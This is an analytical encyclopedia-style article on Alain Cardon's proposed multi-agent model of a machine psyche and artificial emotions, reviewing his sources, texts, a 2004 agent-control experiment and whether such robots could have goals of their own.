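# Alain Cardon's constructible model of a psychic system and artificial emotions

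## What Cardon proposed and where he set it out

Alain Cardon's constructible model of a psychic system is a plan for software that would have thoughts, emotions and wishes of its own. Cardon, a French computer scientist, uses the term "psychic system" for the whole organisation that produces thoughts, feelings and intentions in a person or a machine. He believes that programmers can reproduce such an organisation by making very large numbers of small programs interact, and he mainly has autonomous robots in mind. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Cardon (2018) states that computer systems "can be equipped with a psyche similar to the human psyche". People dispute whether anything in such a machine would count as feeling. They also dispute the more practical questions of whether Cardon's texts describe the parts in enough detail to build the system, and how much of it has been built.

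Cardon worked in Paris at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of Pierre and Marie Curie University. After retiring, he joined LITIS, a computing laboratory at the engineering school INSA Rouen. The publisher of his 2018 book describes him as leading research there, while the CNRS, France's national research organisation, lists him as an associate researcher.

### Agents, and what "constructible" claims

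An agent is a program with an internal state and some freedom to decide when to act. Colloc (2017) describes the two usual kinds in *L'éthique des systèmes d'information autonomes vers une pensée artificielle*. Reactive agents are crude and only respond to what they meet. Programmers use them to imitate ants. Each artificial ant marks good routes through a network with one "pheromone" and bad routes with another, and other ants react to the marks, so the colony finds a path that no single ant worked out. Cognitive agents are bigger. Each has a memory, goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and coordinates with the others by sending messages. A multi-agent system is a collection of agents whose overall behaviour comes from these exchanges.

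Cardon's agents are light, like the ants, but they carry symbols and can change over time. They also act and communicate without prompting. Some hold elements of meaning, and others track the activity of that first group as a shape. He wants a system with so many agents that their organisation matters more than the abilities of any one.

"Constructible" means that someone could build the system as software from the parts the model describes. Cardon (1998) already promised such a system in *Les systèmes adaptatifs à architecture d'agents dynamiques*, calling it "effectivement implémentable" (actually implementable).

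*Vers une technologie de la conscience ?* (2013), a survey of theories of consciousness by a working group of the French Académie des technologies, offers a useful standard for judging Cardon's proposal. The group wrote that a modeller of complex phenomena has to define the elements that generate the basic movements and the rules by which they communicate and synchronise, then set them going and observe what happens. A book can define the elements and rules, but observing what happens requires a running program.

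Cardon also calls his approach "constructivist", which is easy to confuse with "constructible". A constructivist account of thought describes the process that assembles it, and such an account can be good without giving enough detail to repeat the assembly. Cardon makes the builder's job harder by rejecting the conventional program specification, which lists the states a program can be in and the steps between them so that an engineer can check the finished program against the list. He calls a system of that type, with an initial and a final state for each thought, "reductive and even absurd" as a model of thinking. He may well be right about minds, but a builder then needs another way to tell whether the program works as intended.

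### What he took from Freud, Damasio and Thom

Cardon takes from Freud the division of the mind into the unconscious, the preconscious and the conscious. In Freud's scheme, the unconscious holds what influences a person but stays out of reach. The preconscious holds what the person could call to mind but is not thinking of now, and the conscious is whatever the person is aware of. In *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle*, the French edition of the same book, Cardon (2018) proposes artificial versions of all three. The English translation attaches "artificial" only to consciousness, which hides how literally he means the parallel. He adds a fourth part, the organizational layer, to unify the others at the level of information and energy.

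Freud's theory is attractive to a software designer because most of a large multi-agent system has to run unnoticed, and the theory provides a place for that activity and a route by which some of it becomes noticed. But a builder would have to know which number in the program stands for Freud's "energy", which, unlike "information", has no established meaning in computing.

Cardon takes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio the idea that thinking requires a body that the thinker feels. Damasio treats consciousness and emotion as inseparable, and distinguishes a core consciousness, which is mostly wordless and has a short memory, from an extended consciousness, which draws on a longer memory of the self. Cardon keeps both levels in his 2004 book, where core consciousness is the perception of oneself perceiving the world, and extended consciousness places the individual in time.

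Damasio also describes a "proto-self", roughly a running record of the body's own condition, and Cardon wants an equivalent for machines. *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes* (2017), which he wrote with his Rouen colleague Mhamed Itmi, describes a software layer that treats a machine's scattered mechanical and electronic parts as its body. The system can then form representations of its own state and posture and act on them without an outside pilot.

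Third, Cardon draws on the mathematician René Thom, whose *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse* (1972) used geometry to describe how a gradual change in conditions can produce a sudden change of form. Cardon applies the general idea to agents. Nobody could follow the messages of a huge population of agents one by one, so he proposes describing the agents' collective activity as a changing shape and using that shape to steer the system.

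### The two founding hypotheses

The Académie des technologies group found that the 2004 book rests on two hypotheses, that artificial thought is computable and that it needs a material body that interacts physically with its surroundings.

Cardon defends the first by replying to three reasons people might have for thinking it false. One is religious or spiritual belief. In his 2018 book, Cardon mentions people for whom thought comes from "an infinite source". He asserts in reply that the thinking system is finite, meaning that its working parts and possible actions have limits, even if those limits are extremely large. This does not refute the belief and will not persuade anyone who holds it. But an engineer can reasonably go ahead without settling the question, so the reply is adequate as a defence of the project, though not as a proof.

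The next doubt comes from physics. Matter and time may be continuous, while a digital computer works in separate steps on numbers of limited precision, so a computer could not reproduce thought if thought depended on that continuity. Cardon places his model above the level of cells and treats surges of neuronal activity as processes "in the computing sense of the term". This comes close to restating his hypothesis, since it assumes that nothing essential is lost by modelling above the cells. A better reply is that computers can approximate a continuous process as finely as time and memory allow, so the doubt only has force if thought depends on infinitely fine detail, which nobody has shown. The question remains open, but it seems both sides should share the burden of proof.

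Finally, even if thought consists of finite, separate processes, it might still be too complex for present computers. Cardon accepted in 2004 that his design called for a massively parallel machine. In 2017, Colloc cited personal computers that ran about 134 billion instructions a second and a Fujitsu supercomputer that performed about ten million billion arithmetic operations a second, and concluded that the hardware now made distributed autonomous systems possible. These figures describe computers in general. Judging whether a machine is large enough for Cardon's system would also require knowing how many agents a single thought takes and how often they exchange messages.

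Cardon's replies remove some obstacles but don't establish that thought is computable, and in 2018 he still called the idea a "central hypothesis". Even if his replies to the three doubts, about religion, physics and complexity, succeed, they leave out objections that many philosophers would put first. Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people recognise some truths they cannot prove, and takes this as a sign that consciousness does something computation cannot. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument is that a machine could give all the right answers by following rules and still understand nothing. David Chalmers asks why there is any experience at all, and thinks the question would remain after science had explained every function of the brain. Searle's and Chalmers's objections are particularly awkward for Cardon because he defines a thought as something the system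 also feels.

For his second hypothesis, about the body, Cardon relies on Damasio's claim that an organism can think only if it can first feel, continually, emotions about the state and posture of its own body. This is suggestive evidence at best, because Damasio's work concerns living creatures, and applying it to robots requires the further assumption that a stream of sensor readings can do for a robot what a felt body does for an animal. Cardon proposes a software layer that treats the hardware as a body to fill this role, but that proposal would need its own test.

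The hypothesis implies that a program running on a desktop computer with no robot attached cannot be a fair trial of the model. It also seems to conflict with the opening of the 2018 book, where Cardon, just after discussing phones and tablets, writes that *all* systems with processors and memories can have intentional thoughts, desires and needs. Perhaps he counts a phone's circuits and sensors as a body. If so, the requirement for a body is much weaker than the argument from Damasio suggests.

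### The texts, from 1998 to 2022

The 1998 text was a 91-page research report in LIP6's own series. The Paris publisher Eyrolles then published the first book, *Conscience artificielle et systèmes adaptatifs*. Cardon has dated this book 1999, while Colloc dates it 2000.

*Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* (2004) is the fullest early statement of the model, a scholarly book whose subtitle describes a "constructible approach" to artificial consciousness. Its four parts cover models and complexity in general; the relations between thought, emotion and consciousness; models of artificial emotion and the proto-self; and artificial thought and the self. Another book, on organised complexity, came out in 2005.

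In 2006 Cardon published a 23-page article in English, centred on robots, in *Cognitive Processing*. It is the only one of the model's main statements that appeared in a scientific journal. Gérard Sabah, who communicated the article for the journal, had his own model of consciousness and later co-chaired the Académie des technologies group, so the audiences of the journal and the academy overlapped somewhat.

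"Un modèle constructible de système psychique" (2011) appeared online through the French site Automates Intelligents. According to a summary by Colloc, a computer scientist at the University of Le Havre, Cardon presents a psychic system that can generate flows of thought, and defines a thought as a dynamic representation that unfolds in time as organised sets of processes. He sets out the system's functions and interactions, draws on psychology for its architecture, and then describes the main software components needed to build it.

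If that is accurate, the 2011 text comes closer to a specification than a purely philosophical essay would. But Colloc says that Cardon is precise about the functions, and says only that he describes the components. A programmer also needs to know precisely what data each component holds and what rule it follows when a message arrives.

Colloc adds that a machine of this kind has no ancestors and no childhood, so its memory begins empty of thoughts and experiences, and suggests that access to the internet could immediately fill the gap with human knowledge and experience. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis about the body, because other people's recorded experience would not give the machine a history of having felt its own posture.

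Marchais and Cardon (2013) then applied the model to mental illness in *Des attracteurs et régulateurs en pathologie mentale*, a nine-page article for medical readers. They describe mental illness in terms of networks of psychic flows and variations in their energy. Cardon and Itmi's book on autonomous systems returned to engineering. It starts with system design and a multi-agent architecture, goes on to tendencies, intent and memory, and ends with a "minimal self" and groups of autonomous systems.

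*Beyond Artificial Intelligence* is a 232-page academic book from ISTE and Wiley with two chapters. The chapter on the human psychic system takes up 112 pages, and the one on its computer version about 84. A table at the front lists 56 definitions, 38 for the human chapter and 18 for the computer chapter. The human chapter is longer, but its account of the mind is also meant to serve as the design for the machine. However, the table of contents names only one algorithm, for producing a series of representations around a chosen theme.

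In his book on physics and life, Cardon (2022) uses agents to represent the formation of space, the physical elements and the first molecules. Robots do not appear in any of the chapter titles.

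## How the system is meant to produce a thought

In his 2006 article on robots, Cardon divided the robot's software into two parts, each a large population of agents. The first uses symbols and concepts to build a representation of the robot moving in its surroundings. The second represents the activity of the first as moving geometric shapes. The system uses these shapes to steer the agents that produced them. Cardon treats the robot's body the same way, so the robot registers its own hardware as a shape.

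Such a shape summarizes what the whole population is doing, and much of the difficulty in Cardon's model comes from deciding what the summary must keep.

### Aspectual and morphological agents

A detailed account of both kinds of agent comes from an earlier project with no robot in it. In 1998, Cardon and Lesage, in *Toward Adaptive Information Systems*, described software to help people in different organisations manage an emergency together. Each user sends a message and marks its subject, a judgement about the subject, and the strength of that judgement. The software creates or alters agents to match. An aspectual agent carries one element of the meaning, for example that the situation is getting more serious, and it moves through four states:

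1. Initialisation: the agent checks whether it has received enough messages, of enough strength, to start.
2. Deliberation: it queries other aspectual agents about their states. If the context is favourable it moves on, and if not it goes back to the first state.
3. Decision: it strengthens some agents, deletes some weak ones, and copies itself into the agent populations of other users.
4. Action: it changes how other agents move through these same four states. The designers now treat its element of meaning as a significant and lasting part of the user's point of view.

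Whether an agent advances depends on how intense the message is and how close its meaning is to the agent's own. The agent looks up this closeness in a table of word meanings. A programmer could write most of this after choosing some thresholds, but the table would be hard to build. Emergency managers use a fairly limited vocabulary, whereas a robot that is supposed to think about anything would need a table that covers every subject.

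The morphological agents work on numerical descriptions of the aspectual agents. Cardon and Lesage give every aspectual agent a state vector, a list of numbers that locates it in an *n*-dimensional space. Distances in this space are supposed to reflect differences in meaning. Small "pre-morphology" agents then appear, each with a position, a weight and a range of action. They attract one another and merge into larger concentrations that trace the shape of the aspectual population. The resulting morphological agents link up in star-shaped groups, which Cardon and Lesage call chreods. In their example, a chreod can mark a singularity, a contradiction, an agreement, or something the system cannot place.

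Two more populations complete the design. Analysis agents use stored plans and past cases to interpret the chreods. Decisional agents then reinforce or suppress agents in the other three populations. This creates a feedback loop in which aspectual activity determines the shape, the shape determines which analyses run, and the decisional agents use the results to change the aspectual activity. Without the decisional agents, the system would interpret each situation in a single pass and have no goal of its own.

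The loop was the least finished part. Cardon and Lesage had concentrated on the morphological agents. They had a limited number of analysis agents, and the decisional agents were still under construction. They also described the decisional process as "hard to stabilize", which is a serious problem for a theory in which a thought is a kind of stabilisation.

Cardon later called this two-way influence coactivity. When one element sends information or energy to another, sending it changes the sender too, whereas a program in ordinary software can send a message without changing. *The Notions of Point of View, Intent and Organizational Memory*, a chapter of *New Autonomous Systems*, the English counterpart of Cardon and Itmi's book, applies the idea to whole populations. An "evaluation organization", which carries the system's dominant tendencies, leads the agents that build representations,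 and their behaviour can alter its control over them.

Coactivity is a sensible goal for a system with no central controller, but it is not enough to make the system work. Two populations that influence each other may settle down, swing back and forth forever, or drive each other to extremes. The outcome depends on how strong the influences are and how quickly they act, so a builder would need those values as well as the principle.

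### Why a stable moment counts as a thought

Cardon and Lesage define emergence as recognising, at a certain time, that the way the organisation is changing has stabilised globally. Twenty years later, Cardon still describes the psychic system as generating the forms of thoughts, which are "stable for a very short time".

The reasoning seems to go like this. While agents for rival interpretations compete, the population has no single content that the system could act on or remember. When one group of agents becomes dominant and stays dominant, the population as a whole has a definite form. This form soon breaks up because the agents keep acting and new information arrives, and the next thought grows out of what remains. An attractive feature of the model is that it gives a stream of thoughts without a central module that does the thinking.

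Stability alone is a poor test, because a population of agents that have all stopped working is also stable. In the 2018 book, Cardon also requires a conscious event to have a duration, constraints and a target that the system has fixed in advance, at least roughly. The event must also put the components into a global state that the system can experience. A programmer could measure the duration and perhaps the match with the target. But the program also needs a threshold for how little change counts as stable, and for how long, and neither the 1998 paper nor the 2004 experiment described below supplies one.

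### The 2004 experiment in controlling agents by shape

In *Massive multi-agent systems control* (2004), Campagne, Cardon and colleagues tested whether a program could steer a population of agents using the population's shape. They rejected tuning agents by hand because it works only for a few. They thought it too restrictive to require every agent to cooperate with its neighbours, since many natural systems work without this. They considered evolving the agents with genetic methods promising, but thought it would leave the designer unable to understand the result.

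Their design has three populations: aspectual, morphological and analysis agents. The analysis agents now do the steering that decisional agents did in 1998. Each aspectual agent computes an "aspectual vector" that describes its condition and activity. If *s* is the agent's state and *v* its vector, this is a function

*v* = *f*(*s*).

All the vectors together form a landscape, and the morphological agents describe its shape. To steer the population, the system also needs agents to change their behaviour so that their later vectors come closer to a target value of *v*. Deriving a vector from a state is easy, but working back from a vector to a state is harder, because many states can produce the same vector and because an agent's condition depends partly on what the others do.

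The experiment used a very simple case, with the goal of keeping the number of agents near 50. Agents drew energy from a shared environment and could request energy from one another. A refusal led to a "fight" in which both agents lost energy, though the one that started it lost less. This fits the definition of coactivity quite well, since the attack also changes the attacker. The program removed any agent whose energy fell below zero, and an agent with enough energy could clone itself. A variable called "eagerness" influenced whether an agent attacked.

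Campagne and colleagues reduced the aspectual vector to one number, "supremacy", which they set equal to the agent's energy. The shape was a histogram of these values, normalised and centred on the mean. A single analysis agent learned which histograms went with a good population size and which with a bad one. Whenever the population left the range from 40 to 60, the aspectual agents adjusted their eagerness, using the difference between the good and bad histograms as feedback.

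The error at each cycle was the population's distance from the nearer limit, or zero inside the range. If the distance is plain subtraction and *N* is the number of agents at cycle *t*, then

*e*(*t*) = max(0, 40 − *N*, *N* − 60),

and the error for a run is the sum of *e*(*t*) over 1,000 cycles. The team ran 500 tests without control and 200 with it, the smaller number being due to the longer computing time. Control improved the system's behaviour in 85% of cases and made it worse in 15%. They suggest that the bad cases came from unlucky starts, in which the analysis agent met no suitable shapes early on and learned the wrong lesson. In some cases fewer than half of the agents had to follow the feedback for the population to stay in range.

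This result comes from a running program, and it supports the idea that a shape can carry useful information about a population. It is weaker evidence that the shape is needed. Normalising a histogram removes the number of agents, so the shape alone cannot distinguish 50 agents from 500, and the analysis agent had to obtain the count directly. A much simpler controller could have used that count to adjust every agent's eagerness. Campagne and colleagues report no comparison with such a controller, so it is hard to know what the morphology added.

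The experiment was also small, with a target of 50 agents, whereas Cardon uses "massive" for systems of several thousand. More importantly, the agents carried energy but no meaning. The team intended the method to work for any problem and wrote that "there is no semantics in the morphology space". This is reasonable for a general control method, but it drops the 1998 design's link between distance and meaning. The experiment therefore tests the steering of a population of agents but not the production of thoughts.

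### The 2018 version

*Beyond Artificial Intelligence* starts from the human brain, where aggregates of neurons carry meaning. These are groups of connected cells whose joint activity represents something, and agents take their place in the machine. Cardon proposes two models. In the first, separate control elements organise the elements of meaning into thoughts. In the second, meaning and control combine in a single "morphological" expression, so the same structures carry the content and guide its development.

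Cardon defines a representation as a temporary form that the system builds and takes as standing for a particular thing. He refers to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described a sign as a relation between the sign, its object, and the interpretation that connects them. A pattern of active agents caused by a ball is about the ball only if the system also takes it as standing for the ball. A thought is a representation that the system both builds and experiences. The 2011 definition that Colloc summarised does not require the system to experience the representation.

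The control elements are regulators and attractors, which Marchais and Cardon had already defined in their 2013 article on mental illness. Regulators are coactive networks that manage the basic elements and the structures they form. Attractors control networks of relations, but they can become autonomous and change the form and behaviour of those structures. In mathematics, by contrast, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards, and it does not control anything. In Cardon's sense, an attractor might keep pulling a person's thoughts back to one subject. Marchais and Cardon think attractors weaken normal regulation in phobias and obsessions, and they connect psychosis with damage to the general loop that regulates the whole system.

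The 2013 definitions explain what regulators are for, but they don't specify what a regulator measures, which agents it can change, by how much, or what happens when two regulators conflict. A programmer would have to decide all of this to write one. The 2018 book names an "aggregate–regulator coactivity rule", under which regulators respond to the aggregates as well as direct them. This again raises the problem of getting two-way influences to stabilize.

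The organizational memory lets earlier thoughts affect later ones. Cardon describes the system as modifying its configurations as it experiences them, and memorising them to help produce later conscious events. Remembering a ball would mean getting the agents to organise themselves again in roughly the earlier form, whereas a conventional program would fetch a stored record. In the 2004 experiment, the analysis agent did something similar but very simple when it learned good histograms and nudged the population back towards them. But restoring a histogram of energy levels does not restore which agent had which level, and for a memory to be about something, the stored form must also preserve meaning.

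In Cardon's model, the organizational layer is meant to hold the system together. He wants to combine a bottom-up account, built from many small connected elements, with a top-down one, built from structured catalogues of concepts, so he uses one type of element, with both a shape and a meaning, at every level. In the French edition, Cardon writes that these elements provide control at several scales "surtout par eux-mêmes" (above all by themselves), like a "nappe organisationnelle". A *nappe* is a sheet or a cloth, which suggests something spread through the whole system more than a fourth part beside the unconscious, preconscious and conscious. The image is helpful, but it makes the layer difficult to locate in a program. A builder cannot add it as a module and would have to produce it through the rules of all the other parts.

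The main change since 2006 is in how the model separates content from shape. The robot article described a system with one part that represented the world and another that represented the first part's activity. The 2018 book begins with a similar separation between meaning and control, then tries to remove it. This is an improvement in principle, because a shape without meaning cannot identify a thought. It also means much more work for the programmer, who could previously measure activity without considering what it was about.

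Cardon has kept the regulators since then. In *Fundamental Generation Systems* (2023), Cardon and El Hami keep the coactivity rule and add an "informational regulator". This regulator belongs to a theory in which animals have a sixth sense that draws on the "informational foundations of the Universe". This makes the model harder to build, because no known device gives a robot access to such foundations.

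### An illustration: a robot sees a red ball

Suppose a robot with a camera has a red ball on the floor in front of it. The agents and numbers in this example are hypothetical.

First, the image has to activate some aspectual agents. For example, agents for "red", "round" and "near" might respond, along with agents for "ball", "tomato" and "balloon", which are often red and round. How the image activates these agents is unspecified. In the 1998 system people labelled their own messages, and the agents in the 2004 experiment had no images to interpret, so the robot needs another way to get from pixels to elements of meaning. A modern image recognition program could do this, but it would then be doing much of the perceiving.

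The agents then compete, perhaps by moving through the four states from 1998. The table gives each agent's activity level, between 0 and 1, at first sight and after each of two possible outcomes.

| Agent | At first sight | Settled on "ball" | Settled on "tomato" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Round | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Near | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Tomato | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
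| Balloon | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sorting the agents' levels into low (below 0.33), middle, and high (above 0.67) gives a shape. At first sight, no agents are low, three are in the middle and three are high. Once the robot has settled on "ball", two are low, none are in the middle and four are high. The activity has separated into two clusters, which a morphological agent could easily detect.

However, the counts for "tomato" are the same. Both outcomes also have the same mean, 0.6, so centring the histogram does not distinguish them. A system that used only the kind of shape from the 2004 experiment could detect that the robot had reached a decision, but not which one. The 1998 vectors might solve this, since they would put "ball" and "tomato" at different points. Somebody would then have to choose the dimensions and give every concept a position, or devise a way for the robot to learn them.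 The 1998 paper proposes various distance measures without specifying one for this purpose.

Suppose the robot currently intends to play. A regulator for that intent raises the activity of "ball" and lowers that of "tomato", and the growing activity of "ball" strengthens the regulator. Cardon's account implies the direction of these effects but not their size. A regulator that is too weak leaves the robot wavering between "ball" and "tomato", while one that is too strong makes it see a ball whenever it wants to play, even when it is looking at a tomato.

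The representation forms when the "ball" pattern holds steady. A programmer might require every level to change by less than 0.05 for ten cycles in a row, but both numbers would be guesses. A stricter rule could leave the robot with no thoughts, while with a looser one, every brief burst of activity could count as a thought.

For the representation to become a thought, the robot must also feel it, but Cardon's definition includes no test for whether it does. He describes a system that experiences its own configurations while modifying and memorising them. A programmer could add agents that change the shape by reading it and then store the result in the organizational memory, which would match this description. But a thermostat with a memory also reads its own state, responds to it and keeps a record, and Cardon's definition requires more than that.

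## Artificial emotions, tendencies and goals the system sets itself

The robot in the red ball example intended to play. In Cardon's model, that intention comes from tendencies, which are lasting inclinations, and from emotions, which change with the situation. Both affect which thoughts the system forms, and therefore what it does. In *New Autonomous Systems*, Cardon and Itmi (2016) describe machines that decide what to do "based on desires", have their own intentions and even know that they are autonomous.

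### What an artificial emotion is

Cardon wants a robot's emotions to arise from the activity of the agents, rather than from a stored number, such as fear = 0.8, and rules that use it. *Towards an Emotional Decision-Making*, which Camus and Cardon presented at a workshop in 2005, describes a design of this kind. Mickaël Camus worked at LIP6 and at Epitech, a computing school near Paris. In their design, a very large number of agents exchange messages without waiting for one another. The system observes the shape of the agents' activity and uses it to generate a "restricted emotion", which then helps produce a plan of action.

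Cardon also worked with Campagne and Camus on a more specific definition, based on loops. Suppose agent A activates B, B activates C, and C activates A again. The activity can then continue after the event that started it has ended, much as a fright outlasts the noise that caused it. If each trip around the loop multiplies the activity by a factor *g*, an initial activity *a*₀ becomes, after *k* trips,

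*a*ₖ = *g*ᵏ *a*₀.

With *g* = 0.9, about 35% of the activity remains after ten trips around the loop. With *g* = 1.1, the activity reaches about 2.6 times its original level and keeps growing. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why a system full of such loops has to damp some and sustain others. The three researchers compare the loops to feedback in electronics, and they identify emotion with the way the system manages its own loops according to their shape.

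By July 2006, the team applying these ideas to a robot had a definition of emotion with measurable parts. Groups of agents gather periodically and disturb the representation of an object, which fades. The kind of disturbance determines the kind of emotion, and the frequency of the gatherings determines its intensity. A programmer could easily count gatherings per second, but classifying disturbances is harder because someone has to decide which way of fading is sorrow and which is joy. The team's program still processed emotions in individual agents and left the collective version for later.

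These definitions describe the form of an emotion more than its meaning. A rhythm in a population of agents isn't pleasant or unpleasant in itself. It might reasonably count as fear if it starts when something threatens what the robot is inclined to protect, but then the robot needs inclinations before it can have fears. Cardon seems to recognise this connection, as his 2018 book covers "affective and tendential states" in one section of about seven pages, where he defines artificial affective states and then the agents that regulate tendencies.

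### Why emotion is supposed to speed up decisions

Camus and Cardon argue that emotion allows rapid decisions in a hostile environment. A slightly earlier project for controlling drones illustrates the idea. In *Generic Simulator Environment for Realistic Simulation*, Camus and El Kadhi describe PALOMA, a program that simulates changing environments and that they also hoped to use to control real vehicles. They imagine three drones on a mission to take photographs, record video and relay radio messages. If radar or missiles detect the drones, the original plan no longer fits, and the drones must quickly change it or turn back.

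Small vehicles have little computing power. Camus and El Kadhi therefore propose that a ground station gather the data from the whole formation, calculate an emotion and send it to the drones. Nobody has to read the data and make a decision, so the drones spend less time in danger. If an operator takes a time *t*ₕ to decide and the station takes *t*ₑ to calculate the emotion, and everything else stays the same, the time saved is

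*t*ₕ − *t*ₑ.

The time saved comes from removing the person. A simple program that ordered a retreat whenever radar detected a drone would also remove the person, and would probably be faster. Camus and El Kadhi include a diagram in which PALOMA shortens the period of danger, but they don't give measured times or compare it with another automatic method.

A better argument would be that emotion reduces the number of options the system has to consider. Suppose each of the three drones has ten possible actions. A planner that checks every combination has to check 10³ = 1,000. If something like fear immediately excludes all but three actions for each drone, only 3³ = 27 combinations remain, which could save a lot of time. But the best plan may be among the 973 that the system never considered. The 2006 definition increases this risk, because an emotion that makes representations fade could remove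 the detail that the decision depends on.

Camus and Cardon support their approach with research on people by Antoine Bechara, Jennifer Lerner and others. Bechara worked with Damasio on patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in emotion, who often make bad decisions although their general intelligence is intact. Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people tend to be pessimistic about risks and angry people optimistic, though both emotions are unpleasant. This research is good evidence that emotions influence human decisions, but it doesn't show that a machine decides faster with an artificial emotion than without one. Lerner and Keltner's finding is also a problem for a designer who wants only a restricted emotion, because a single scale from bad to good couldn't distinguish fear from anger.

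The drone proposal also fits poorly with Cardon's hypothesis that thought needs a body. The ground station would calculate the emotion and the drones would receive it by radio, so it is unclear which body feels it. Perhaps the station and the drones together form one scattered body, as in Cardon and Itmi's later work, but then a drone that lost its radio link would lose its emotions.

Camus and El Kadhi had written the module that describes the initial environment, though it needed changes. They had prototypes of the simulation engine and the module that generates environments, but not of the module that was supposed to keep the simulation realistic. They presented emotional autonomy as future development. The 2005 workshop paper then addressed the decision-making level of PALOMA for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Its abstract presents a model and a purpose, but gives no decision times and no comparison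 of the robot with and without emotions.

### From a tendency to an action

Cardon and Itmi want a system's goals to come from inside it, whereas most robots that engineers call autonomous pursue goals that somebody set in advance. They assume that beliefs, desires and intentions exist only in the architecture as a whole, as patterns in the organised behaviour of many simpler agents, although some designers give every agent its own. On this view, a tendency to play would be something like a bias in the whole population of agents, which lets those connected with balls and playmates become active more easily than others, rather than an order that one agent gives to the rest.

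In rough outline, an action starts with the system's tendencies, knowledge and perceptions, which together make some things matter more than others. In *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes*, the French edition, Cardon and Itmi call this the "souci du moment" (concern of the moment). The system settles on an intent, and the agents build a representation around it. The system then makes a plan, carries it out, evaluates it and memorises it so that later plans can improve.

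Cardon and Itmi list 21 algorithms, and six of the titles refer to tendencies. One is for the "action of a tendency" and another for the "activation of a tendency in the minimal Self". They introduce the minimal Self after a scaled-down system, the "artificial proto-self". A separate algorithm determines "a new concrete intent". The list is encouraging because it means that Cardon and Itmi saw these steps as procedures and tried to write them down. But it gives only the titles of the procedures, not what they calculate, so we can't tell from the list alone whether a programmer could use them.

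Two of the titles refer to a "modulation component" that supervises the choice of intent, and one calls it "central". This is surprising, since Cardon and Itmi also insist that a multi-agent system has no global, centralized control. These positions are compatible if the component only adjusts how strongly the tendencies compete. If it chooses which tendency prevails, the design has a central controller, and explaining where the system's goals come from mostly means explaining that component.

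A small hypothetical example shows what any such procedure has to deal with. The rule and numbers here are not Cardon's. Suppose a robot has a tendency to play, with strength 0.7, and a tendency to save energy, with strength 0.4. It can fetch a ball or go to its charger. The score of each possible intent *i* is

*S*(*i*) = Σₖ *t*ₖ *r*ᵢₖ,

where *t*ₖ is the strength of tendency *k* and *r*ᵢₖ is how well the intent serves that tendency, from 0 to 1.

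| Tendency | Strength | Serves it: fetch the ball | Serves it: go to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Save energy | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score | | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The robot fetches the ball. As its battery runs down, its tendency to save energy grows, and once that tendency passes 0.63, the robot leaves for the charger. After a few seconds of charging, the tendency drops back below 0.63 and the robot returns to the ball, a cycle that could keep repeating.

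One solution is to add a bonus to whatever the robot is already doing. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot plays until the tendency to save energy exceeds 0.73, then charges until it falls below 0.53. With a bonus of 0.4, playing scores 1.03, which the tendency to save energy can never exceed, so the robot plays until its battery is flat. Cardon and Itmi have a "principle of continuity engagement" and a "bifurcation principle" for leading the intent. The names suggest they had noticed the conflict between persisting and switching. A builder would still need to choose the size of the bonus or give the system a way to learn it.

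### Whether the goals are the system's own

In this example, nobody told the robot to go to the charger at three o'clock, but that isn't enough to make going there the robot's own goal in the sense Cardon wants. A given goal is one a designer states, such as photographing a bridge. A derived goal, such as flying below the clouds to get the photograph, is one the system adopts because it serves a given goal or a tendency that a designer installed. An original goal would be one the system pursues for its own sake and that no designer put there, directly or indirectly.

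Cardon's mechanism can clearly accommodate given goals, such as the drones' mission, and it provides a believable route to derived goals. Somebody has to supply the first tendencies, because a newly started machine has no past from which to acquire them. If a designer installs a tendency to play, the robot's intent to fetch a particular ball derives from that tendency, even if the designer never thought of balls. The robot's behaviour may surprise its designer, but surprise is a poor test of originality, since chess programs often surprise their programmers while pursuing the goal of winning.

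Learning makes it harder to tell whether a goal is derived or original. If a person always brings the ball through the same door, the robot may learn to wait there. At first, this goal derives from its tendency to play. If someone removes that tendency and the robot stops going to the door, the goal was still derived. If it keeps going, it might just have a habit. But if it also finds another route when someone blocks the corridor, it is treating the door as worth reaching, and "original goal" starts to look like a fair description.

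For this to happen, the system must be able to form new tendencies or change old ones. Cardon and Itmi include a section on the "internal choice of expressed tendencies" and an algorithm for the "bifurcation of tendencies", but choosing or switching between tendencies could involve only those that the designer supplied. Coactivity is a more promising source of original goals. If the agents that carry the tendencies change whenever they steer the others, the tendencies may gradually drift from what the designer specified. However, this drift could equally well produce a machine with no particular goals.

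Cardon could reply that the standard is unfair, because people don't choose their first inclinations either. Hunger and attachment come with the body, parents and teachers add more, and hardly anyone concludes that adults have no goals of their own. This good reply suggests that a goal can belong to a system that did not invent it, as long as the system can examine the goal and sometimes give it up. Cardon's design might well meet that weaker standard. But then the important capacity is revising tendencies, and a demonstration in which a robot merely acts on the tendencies it received would provide little evidence of that capacity.

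In *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes*, Cardon and Itmi want the machines to behave "comme ils en ont envie" (as they feel like behaving), but within the bounds of a shared social life. If the designer fixes those bounds permanently, the machine can't revise some of its most important inclinations, but bounds it can revise don't reliably restrain it. Human societies handle the same problem with laws, upbringing and other people's disapproval, none of which a designer can install as a module.

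### Mental disorder as a failure of regulation

A system can acquire a goal that no designer intended when its controller stops responding to the rest of the system. Cardon and the psychiatrist Pierre Marchais explain mental illness in roughly the same way. Their 2013 article treats disorders as "bifurcations", points where the system's balance breaks and its representations take a different course.

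Besides phobias and obsessions, the neuroses they discuss include anxiety and physical symptoms with a psychological origin. They consider neuroses relatively superficial and psychoses, such as delusions, hallucinations, states of excitement and some depressions, deeper. They also describe the boundaries between disorders as somewhat fuzzy, which they think helps explain why disorders occur together and turn into one another.

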